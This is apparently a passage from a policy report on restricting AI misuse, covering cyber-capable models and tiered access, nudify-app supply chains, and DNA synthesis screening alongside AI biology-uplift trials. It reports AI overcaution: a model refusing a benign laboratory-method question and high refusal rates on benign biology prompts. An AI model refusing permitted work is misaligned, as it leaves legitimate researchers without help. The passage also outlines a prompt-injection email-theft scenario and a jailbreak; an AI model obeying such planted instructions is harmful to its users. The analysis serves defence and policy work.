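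The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere. It helps less with hacking, because a developer can't remove the ability to find flaws in code without making the model worse at programming.

Filtering also affects attackers and defenders alike. Tiered access can restore an ability for vetted professionals, but anyone who downloads a filtered model has to add the missing knowledge themselves. Filtering affects only models whose developers choose to do it, so an attacker can use an unfiltered model from another developer or an older one already in circulation.

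### Tools and permissions

A model needs tools to carry out an attack itself. *The Offensive Frontier*, a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because the danger also depends on its scaffolding, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, but the results with cheaper models and better scaffolding support its argument.

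Tools are not necessarily a good place to intervene. Security staff scan their own networks for weaknesses with the same programs that attackers use. Much of this software is free to copy, so no supplier can withdraw it, and a model that can program can write a replacement. Internet access is even harder to restrict, because nearly every use of it is legitimate.

Permissions are more useful for protecting an honest user's agent from attack. As Rescorla explains, a program called a *wrapper* gives the model a list of available tools and runs the ones it calls. The model can use only those tools, so whoever runs the wrapper sets the limits, and a criminal who runs their own wrapper can make every tool available.

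Suppose an agent summarises a user's email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox. The theft needs three things:

access to the mailbox AND the attacker's message AND a way to send data out

The ability to send data out is a strict prerequisite for stealing data through an email agent, so the user can prevent the theft by letting the agent read mail but not send anything. This also stops the agent from answering routine messages. If the user instead approves each outgoing message, the agent can still reply, but the approvals take up the user's time.

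Tool permissions fail if one permitted tool can do the work of many others. An agent that can run any command on a computer can send data in dozens of ways, even if it has no tool labelled "send email". Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. Anthropic similarly requires organisations with Red Team Access to control outgoing network connections.

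The owner of a targeted system can also set permissions. If a company's accounts require a physical security key, an attacker cannot log in with a stolen password alone, whichever model or tools they have.

### Fixing the flaws instead

An attack on a company might need:

(withheld model OR another model OR skilled person) AND (flaw A OR flaw B OR stolen password)

Withholding a model removes one of the alternatives in the first bracket. Fixing flaw A stops every attacker who depended on it, whatever model they use, and inconveniences legitimate users only while they install the update. But an attacker can still look for flaw B or steal a password.

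The models have made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check and fix them. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers:

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
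| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Fixed, out of those 530 | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws are as likely to be genuine as the checked ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Maintainers would have had to fix about 130 flaws a week to fix all 3,900 in the seven months before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

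The May figures came early, since maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thinks it missed some fixes. But Anthropic also says the count was low partly because the people who handle flaws were already overloaded and its reports added to their work. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average.

Organisations with paid staff did better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. This suggests that open-source projects lacked people more than they lacked access to the best model.

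Anthropic's initial spending did not reflect this. The company offered up to $100 million in model use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that it added a $35 million fund for open-source software in August.

The number of fixes is a poor measure of the attacks prevented, because attackers may never use most flaws. If attackers would exploit 2% of 1,000 flaws, fixing half at random would still leave about 10 of the 20 they would use. If AI doubled the number of flaws found and attackers still exploited 2%, they would exploit 40 instead of 20.

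In this example, most fixes prevent no attack, but nobody knows in advance which ones will prevent one. Defenders can improve their odds by starting with flaws in widely used software that attackers can reach over the internet. They also have to install each fix quickly, since its release can show attackers where the flaw is.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical disclosures in October, including flaws in the programming language PHP and in GitLab, a service for storing code. Lambert reads the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working. It could also mean that defenders were still dealing with flaws that the head start was meant to let them fix.

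Withholding a model works best when defenders also fix flaws, because the delay gives them time to do so before attackers have the same model. Without repairs, the delay only postpones the attacks.

### Determined users switch

Rescorla argues that preventing sophisticated users from misusing AI is impractical. Safeguards on hosted models are "modestly effective", but these users can switch to open-weight models that are already powerful enough for many purposes. Rescorla therefore argues that policy should focus on the consequences of misuse.

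The lag figures support Rescorla's claim over a period of years, but a restriction could still help in the meantime. Suppose a restriction stops 80% of the people who would misuse a model. At first a quarter of those stopped find a substitute, and this share rises steadily to all of them over seven months as open-weight models improve. The restriction prevents 30% of the misuse during those seven months and none afterwards.

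Delaying attackers' access to better models may be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Rescorla thinks that AI currently favours attackers over defenders and may do so for some time, which is itself a reason for delay.

Sophisticated attackers don't always switch, either. Drawing on Anthropic's account, RUSI describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used its own scaffolding and a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. RUSI cites the case to show that scaffolding and skill matter as much as having the newest model, but the case also shows that a capable group chose a commercial model despite the risk of detection. Better open-weight models have since made that choice less necessary.

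### Defenders lose access

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, at most about one in a thousand of those who would need such tools.

Those 200 were not a random sample, since Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs the repair, so starting with those partners makes sense for the same reason as treating the best-connected people first in an epidemic. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), by an independent developer, also supported the initial restriction.

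This is a weaker defence of keeping access narrow for long, because a hospital or a small software company has its own systems that no Glasswing partner will examine. The October tiers partly address this problem, since an individual can now apply with a passport and expect a decision in two days, but applicants still need a paid account and acceptable documents.

Defenders who have access can lose it suddenly. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, citing a disputed jailbreak among its reasons. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not easily comply otherwise. Red Hot Cyber reports that this cut off the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to protect critical infrastructure.

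Anthropic later restored both models, but the episode shows that defenders who depend on a hosted model can lose access to it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a defender has already downloaded. A hospital or power company that relies on a hosted model for security could keep an open-weight model as a backup, even if it is several months behind the hosted one.

### Who decides who gets access

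RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but objects that companies and governments are setting the tiers case by case, without shared standards. A US executive order in June gave the government voluntary early access to new models above a classified threshold, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials evaluate models, but under published legal powers.

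According to RUSI, this arrangement concentrates power. A company negotiating alone with a government has little leverage, and giving the government early access may bring the company contracts that make it reluctant to refuse the government. Countries outside the United States have reason to build their own models or adopt open-weight Chinese ones, as Singapore's national programme has done. Restrictions meant to keep capable models from people who would misuse them could therefore increase demand for models that nobody can restrict.

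Companies also judge their own safeguards. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-class model to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company changed its position. The safeguards may have improved, since outside testers had examined the new classifiers, but Anthropic decided they were sufficient while also selling the model.

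Someone has to decide who gets a dangerous capability first. Releasing it to everyone is also a decision, and nobody can reverse it if the weights are public. To prevent arbitrary decisions, the people who make them have to be constrained. Anthropic now publishes the evidence it expects from applicants and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It still reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants cannot appeal to an independent body. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, and that organisation could also hear appeals.

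## Sexual deepfake apps and the companies they depend on

Nudify apps reach and charge many of their customers through a few large companies. Apple and Google run the app stores, Meta sells much of the advertising, and Visa and Mastercard handle card payments. Any of these companies can cut off an app, and Apple removed dozens in 2026. But almost nobody has measured whether people then make fewer fake nudes. The most detailed before-and-after evidence is about a large site for sharing deepfakes that closed in 2025. Activity on other sites then increased.

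### From image model to shared picture

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 types, from training data to payment processors. Usually, somebody adapts a general image model and builds an app or website around it, so that a customer only has to upload a photograph. Advertisements, search engines and app stores bring in customers, hosting companies keep the service online, and payment companies collect the money. The customer may keep the picture, post it, send it to classmates or use it for blackmail.

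The table combines this map with counts from *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) and from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

| Link | Concentration | Ways round a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| General image model | A few popular open-weight models, plus hosted ones | Keep using a downloaded copy |
| Model fine-tuned on one person | Most public ones were on one sharing site | Train another |
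| App or website | More than 200 dedicated tools | Relaunch under a new name |
| Advertising | Tens of thousands of ads on Meta's platforms | Open new accounts and pages |
| App store | Apple and Google | Use a website or messaging app |
| Hosting | A few large companies served 62 of 85 sites | Move to another host |
| Log-in service | Google's log-in system was on 54 of 85 sites | Build a separate log-in |
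| Card payment | Visa and Mastercard | Take cryptocurrency |
| Circulation | Social media, forums and more than 50 dedicated sites | Post somewhere else |

App stores and card networks are the most concentrated links, but only a business that sells to ordinary phone users needs them. A person who wants a fake nude has other routes:

photograph of the victim AND (nudify app OR general-purpose chatbot OR open-weight model on a home computer)

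The photograph is a strict prerequisite, but nobody can realistically restrict it because most people have pictures online. App stores matter mainly to the first of the three alternatives.

The chatbot route can be the easiest to close because one company may control all of it. In December 2025, users of the social network X made thousands of sexualised pictures of women and girls with Grok, a chatbot from the company that also ran X. That company could change the model, the chatbot and X's posting rules on its own.

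Developers can also restrict the training data. An undressing app from 2019 did not work on pictures of men because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women. But Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce sexual images of children after developers had filtered the data. A model can probably combine what it learned from separate, lawful pictures, which makes this ability harder to filter out than specialised knowledge of biology.

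### Models fine-tuned on real people

Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models fine-tuned to depict a particular person. These models had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. Their subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 models the researchers examined in detail, 96% depicted women, with no sign that the women had agreed.

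These figures measure the supply of models, not the number of fake nudes. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures and judged sexual purpose from each model's name, tags and description. The main sharing site banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave sexual terms out of those fields. Some downloaders may have wanted ordinary portraits, but one person can make any number of pictures from a single download, and the count leaves out privately shared models.

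Because one site hosted most of these models, it could remove most of the public supply at once. That would stop people who lack the skill or patience to train their own, but it would not affect copies already downloaded. Training a replacement took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. A fine-tuned model of the victim also makes deepfakes easier to produce but isn't required, since newer nudify tools need just one photograph.

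### What the app-store totals include

The Tech Transparency Project reached its count of 135 apps using four test accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google. One account in each pair had parental controls. The researchers entered 14 search terms, downloaded the first 15 apps for each term and tested them on AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist. Apple blocked five of the terms and Google blocked four.

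Parental controls reduced the number of sexualized image apps that teen test accounts could reach on Apple's store, but not on Google's. According to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026), the Apple account with controls reached 24 apps and the one without reached 61. On Google's store, the account with controls reached 51 and the one without reached 47. Both stores base age ratings on developers' own descriptions, so a developer can get past the controls by describing an app misleadingly.

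The project had run two similar tests earlier in the year. The table's information on removals comes from People of Color in Tech (2026), IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* and EconoTimes.

| Report, 2026 | Apps found | Downloads | Revenue | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 on Google's store, 47 on Apple's | 705 million | $117 million | Apple 28, Google several |
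| April | 38 | 483 million | $122 million | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Apple 25, Google 6 |

Between April and October the number of apps rose less than fourfold, but downloads rose elevenfold. A change in search terms probably explains much of the difference. In April the Tech Transparency Project used seven terms, nearly all about nudity, deepfakes or face-swapping. In October it added general terms for photo editors and video generators, which bring up popular apps that most people use for other things.

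The 5.5 billion therefore includes every download of these apps, whatever the customer wanted the app for. The 135 apps also include some that can put a woman in a bikini or lingerie, and the project did not report how many could produce full nudity. Apple disputed the "nudify" label for some of the editing apps. The $3.9 billion is the apps' total revenue, of which Apple and Google take a share, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) treats it as money the two companies made.

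The test shows that a child could easily find apps with this function. It also suggests a restriction that would interfere less with legitimate uses than removing every app that can be misused. On October 16 Apple announced that apps must prevent and remove intimate images made without consent. A photo editor could meet that rule by blocking one kind of edit and keeping the rest.

By September 28, Apple and Google had removed 31 of the 135 apps, about a quarter. Removed apps keep working on phones that already have them, so stopping existing users requires restricting something the app needs each time it is used, such as the server that processes the photographs.

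### Apps that hid their purpose

App store reviewers can reject an app only for what they see in it. In November 2026, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet-photo editors. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that each app contacted a server that determined whether it showed the innocent features or a hidden deepfake tool. One way to reach the hidden tool was through an explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms. Someone who installed the app directly from the store would probably see nothing wrong.

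Apple replied that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later changed the website each app loaded its content from. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED supplied the web domains. Google had already removed most of those apps that were on its store, according to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026).

The non-profit AI Forensics, which traced the network, found 444 app records in the websites' settings, but far fewer apps were available at any one time. On September 11, 27 were on Google's store and 21 on Apple's. The total is large partly because the developers had gone through many apps, so counting removals is a poor way to judge success.

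In Meta's public database, AI Forensics found more than 84,000 ads since January that matched the network's pattern. If Meta had passed the suspicious ones to Apple and Google, their reviewers could have opened the apps through those ads and seen the hidden version. Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other items linked to the domains, and had blocked 209 apps from advertising.

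### Cutting off the advertising

Some services depend heavily on a single source of customers. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic* described a site whose operators responded to each removal by creating new Facebook pages with AI-generated profile pictures. They also advertised new web addresses that led to the same site. Meta supplied most of the site's traffic, but the operators could easily get new accounts.

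Meta promised a crackdown in June 2025 but still ran more than 25,000 nudifier ads that year, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. Indicator's later audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that at least 5,909 ads promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Checking new ads against those reports could have stopped about half of the ads in the audit. The operators would then have needed new domains and publisher names as well as new pages, although domains cost little.

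Advertising agencies are another possible target. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project linked 210 Facebook pages to GatherOne, a Chinese agency, and that 43 of them ran more than 7,600 ads for apps that make sexual images without consent. GatherOne responded by suspending new advertising accounts for nudify and face-swap services, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). Nobody appears to have published counts of its ads from before and after the suspension.

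Cutting off ads should affect new customers more than existing ones. The Daily Herald reported on a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half of whom said they had used nudify tools on pictures of themselves or others. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said many teenagers already know how to reach the tools through messaging apps or websites.

### What happened after suppliers withdrew

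In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters giving Apple and Google 28 days to remove 13 apps and cut ties with their developers. TechSpot reports that the letters accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps, processing payments and taking a share. Because Apple and Google handle both downloads and in-app purchases, they can simultaneously cut off two services a developer depends on.

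Apple removed several apps within days, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). The Tech Transparency Project still found 135 in its next report. The letters may have reduced the use of the named apps, but no published data compare overall use before and after the letters. The project's own counts can't substitute for such data because its search terms changed.

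Chiu had earlier sued the websites themselves. The first case, in August 2024, covered 16 sites with more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten sites had shut down and one company had accepted a permanent ban and a $100,000 penalty, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). The city has not shown how many visitors went to other sites. By February 2026, it had sued the operators of 22 services (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

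The evidence on payments is even thinner. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) that a large model-sharing site turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment processors dropped it. The counterfeit-software sellers of 2011 largely lacked that substitute. Payment pressure could still work by making a site change what it hosts, but no one has published a comparison of how many models of real people this site hosted before and after the processors left. Hawkins and colleagues' figures could serve as the baseline.

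Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did collect before-and-after data on another case. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. A week later, one of the largest deepfake-sharing sites closed, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn.

The researchers followed three other forums for 48 weeks. They used activity in other kinds of pornography on each forum to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the law and the closure. Deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums. Posts and requests increased and stayed higher, and in some cases new contributors joined.

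This is good evidence that the closure did not suppress deepfakes elsewhere, but it does not show that the total stayed the same, because the study covers only the forums that stayed open. If the closed site had hosted 100 new posts a week and the other forums gained 60, the total would have fallen by 40 even though the others were busier. One forum's activity also began rising before the House vote, perhaps because users anticipated the law or because the tools were improving. The categories studied on another forum include AI-generated pictures in general, some of which may not show a real person.

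The closed site was smaller than its reputation suggests. An earlier study found 48,734 posts on it, while the relevant categories on two of the surviving forums held about 104,000 and 359,000. The site had grown out of Reddit's 2018 ban of a deepfake community with more than 90,000 subscribers, many of whom moved there, according to Ding and colleagues. Members also got technical help on the site, and losing that help may have slowed the making of new tools, an effect that post counts would not measure.

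The UK and the EU have moved to ban the tools themselves. A ban gives officials grounds to act before anyone shares a picture. Where the developers are abroad, as in the network that WIRED investigated, officials have to enforce it mainly through app stores, hosts and payment companies. There are no before-and-after data on either ban, but researchers could compare changes in countries with and without bans, as Dobkin and colleagues did with American states that restricted cold medicines at different times.

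### Acting after somebody has made the picture

Downstream measures can apply to pictures from any source, including an open-weight model on a home computer. They can also deal with pictures that already exist, which restricting apps will not remove.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images promptly when victims report them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of removals on the three forums, but their data end in September 2025, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether the removal duty works. A forum that ignores the law may also ignore removal requests, and its host or payment company then becomes a target again.

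Removing a picture usually starts with a victim who knows about it. StopNCII.org, a free service, lets adults create a digital fingerprint of an image on their own device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to block copies. A victim who has heard about a picture but doesn't have a copy can't fingerprint it, and people may keep sharing it in a private group chat. Only upstream action can protect someone who never learns that the picture exists.

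Prosecutors can charge the person who made or shared a picture, and a victim at school may know who that was. Finding the company behind the tool is harder. San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the images carry no marks that lead back to the website. Investigators may have to search the offender's phone or payment records. American state laws add another difficulty, because several prohibit creating these images but do not specify whether the "creator" is the user, the app's maker or the developer of the model.

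Cutting off an app can protect many future victims without anyone identifying its users, but it doesn't help a student whose picture is already going round a school. That student may need counselling and help getting the picture taken down, and the school may need to deal with whoever shared it. Taiwan's health ministry runs a centre where victims can report sexual images and get advice, whichever app or model produced them.

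## Biological misuse and the supply of synthetic DNA

Anyone with a photograph and the right software can make a fake nude. A biological weapon also takes physical materials and laboratory work, so suppliers have a chance to withhold the materials. One of these is *synthetic DNA*, which a company or a machine builds to a sequence the customer chooses. Synthetic DNA is harder to replace than the information AI models provide, much of which people can find elsewhere, so it is closer to a strict prerequisite.

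### Is AI required?

Skilled people do not need AI to make a virus. Researchers synthesised one chemically in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*), long before chatbots could advise on laboratory work. It is less clear whether AI lets unskilled people do the same.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

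The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at first, and GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could do rather than how well their safeguards worked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. AI was therefore not a strict prerequisite even for novices, at least in a laboratory that already had everything they needed. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

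So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

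Withholding AI would then prevent about 30% of novices' successes at such a task, by the formula for facilitators, (p1 − p0)/p1. It would prevent about 62% at the top of the range and none at the bottom.

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a 2026 trial with eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Ten people without a scientific background did the written questions, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience did the coding exercises. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two trials are not directly comparable, because a novice can copy a model's answer to a written question but must do laboratory work by hand.

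### Why the laboratory result may already be out of date

Before the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's authors for the research organisation METR (2026). One explanation for the gap between that score and the trial's results is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

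Bad advice also played a part. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks, which began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as passing that step, and 12 of them finished the task. But only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was perhaps 41%, not 21%, although nobody can know how the others would have done with a better plan.

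Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and they handle poorly written questions better. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tests are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

AI is also taking over some of the practical work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a laboratory robot and its instruments, while people still designed the experiments and operated the bench. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. GPT-6 Astra did better on the test than GPT-5.6 Sol but still had weaknesses.

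Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models and published the results, so the effect of these improvements on novices is unknown, though it is probably larger than the 2025 estimate. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience was never a reliable barrier, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

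Novices may not be the most important group either, because a modest gain for someone already close to succeeding could matter more than a large gain for a novice. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), scientists from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

The trial also left out the stage of acquiring a laboratory, equipment and materials, which AI can't complete by giving advice. Hong and colleagues supplied all of these, including ready-made DNA. Outside a trial, a person has to get them from somebody.

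### How suppliers screen orders

Biologists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and treatments. University and company laboratories usually order it online from a supplier, which makes it and posts it to them. Some laboratories own a *benchtop synthesiser*, a machine that makes DNA on site.

A supplier that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and a match is called a *sequence of concern*. A vaccine developer may need the same sequence as an attacker, so the supplier also checks the customer, for example by confirming that they belong to a real institution and have a legitimate use for the order. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, which is US health department guidance, recommends that everyone who transfers a sequence of concern verify the recipient and keep records.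 It also recommends that makers of benchtop machines check sequences and customers.

Not every supplier does this. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes targets that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily.

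Synthetic DNA would not be a strict prerequisite for biological misuse even if every order were screened. Biologists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Those methods generally require more skill and starting biological material, so screening should be most effective against people who have neither.

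### Screening and AI-designed proteins

Comparing a sequence with known ones works less well if the sequence is new. Biologists now use AI to design proteins, and a redesigned protein might keep its function while the DNA encoding it no longer resembles anything in a database.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening software could recognise such redesigns of dangerous proteins. Thousands got past the software. The researchers then worked with suppliers and software developers on an update, and in a second trial the updated tools caught 97% of the sequences judged most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec.

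The risk from the remaining 3% is hard to estimate. The researchers relied on computer predictions and made none of the proteins, so some of the missed designs might not function. The 97% figure also applies to the updated tools, which help only the suppliers that install them.

The episode shows an advantage of screening over restrictions on downloadable models. Once the developers had fixed the screening software, every supplier using it could check later orders more effectively, whereas a model's developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

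### The law in the US, the UK and the EU

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways for a government to promote screening: voluntary guidance, which the UK has; conditions on public research funding, which the US has; and a legal duty on all suppliers, which the EU is considering.

| | Current position | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
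| US | Condition of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027 | Bills that would cover suppliers whoever their customers are |
| UK | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Ministers considering legislation |
| EU | No common rule; national rules differ or do not exist | European Biotech Act |

The US policy dates from November 5, 2026. It replaces a 2024 framework that was also tied to research funding but largely let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new requirements. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check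 its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's whole institution.

But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both customers the policy covers and customers it doesn't may screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. 王 reports that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers do not have to buy back or replace the old ones. NIST also has under a year to do a great deal of work, without guaranteed funding.

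Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would close part of this gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one that would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen, and would check compliance with audits and simulated attacks. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in controls that fall on another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. Under such a law, firms that already screen would no longer have to compete with firms that save money by not screening.

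A UK government policy paper confirms that the 2024 guidance is voluntary. By August 2026 ministers were considering whether to amend existing laws to require screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The European Commission presented its Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national screening rules diverge or are missing. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026. The position they adopted that day was on a separate directive, so it did not bring screening into law.

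American rules may affect screening abroad before other countries legislate. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep access to the US market.

### Screening DNA compared with restricting models

A supplier has to make the DNA for each order, so it can decide each time whether to refuse. The developer of an open-weight model can make that decision only once, before release, because information is so easy to copy.

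| | Screening synthetic DNA | Restricting AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | DNA companies and makers of benchtop machines, not all of which screen | A few leading developers of hosted models, plus many developers of open-weight ones |
| Legitimate users affected | Mainly people who order sequences of concern | Potentially anyone with a question about biology |
| Main substitute | Benchtop machines without built-in screening | Open-weight models a few months behind |
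| After a failure | Suppliers can improve checks on later orders | Providers can improve hosted models but cannot recall downloaded ones |

Restrictions on models can affect harmless research. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which a biologist asked several models about a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the open-weight models answered, and an expert marked the best of them higher than the older Claude Opus 5. One of the open-weight answers cost five cents. The test had only one question and one marker, but it shows how a restriction can inconvenience a legitimate user while leaving an easy substitute available.

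Broader tests also find many refusals of benign questions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly gives models a set of 542 hazardous and benign biology prompts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of benign prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. The benign set deliberately includes questions close to the boundary between benign and hazardous, so most biologists would probably meet fewer refusals.

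Tiered access can reduce this burden for some researchers. OpenAI, for instance, offers its specialised life-science model only to organisations it has approved (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). Developers can also filter hazardous biology out of the training data, which affects fewer ordinary questions than a broad refusal does.

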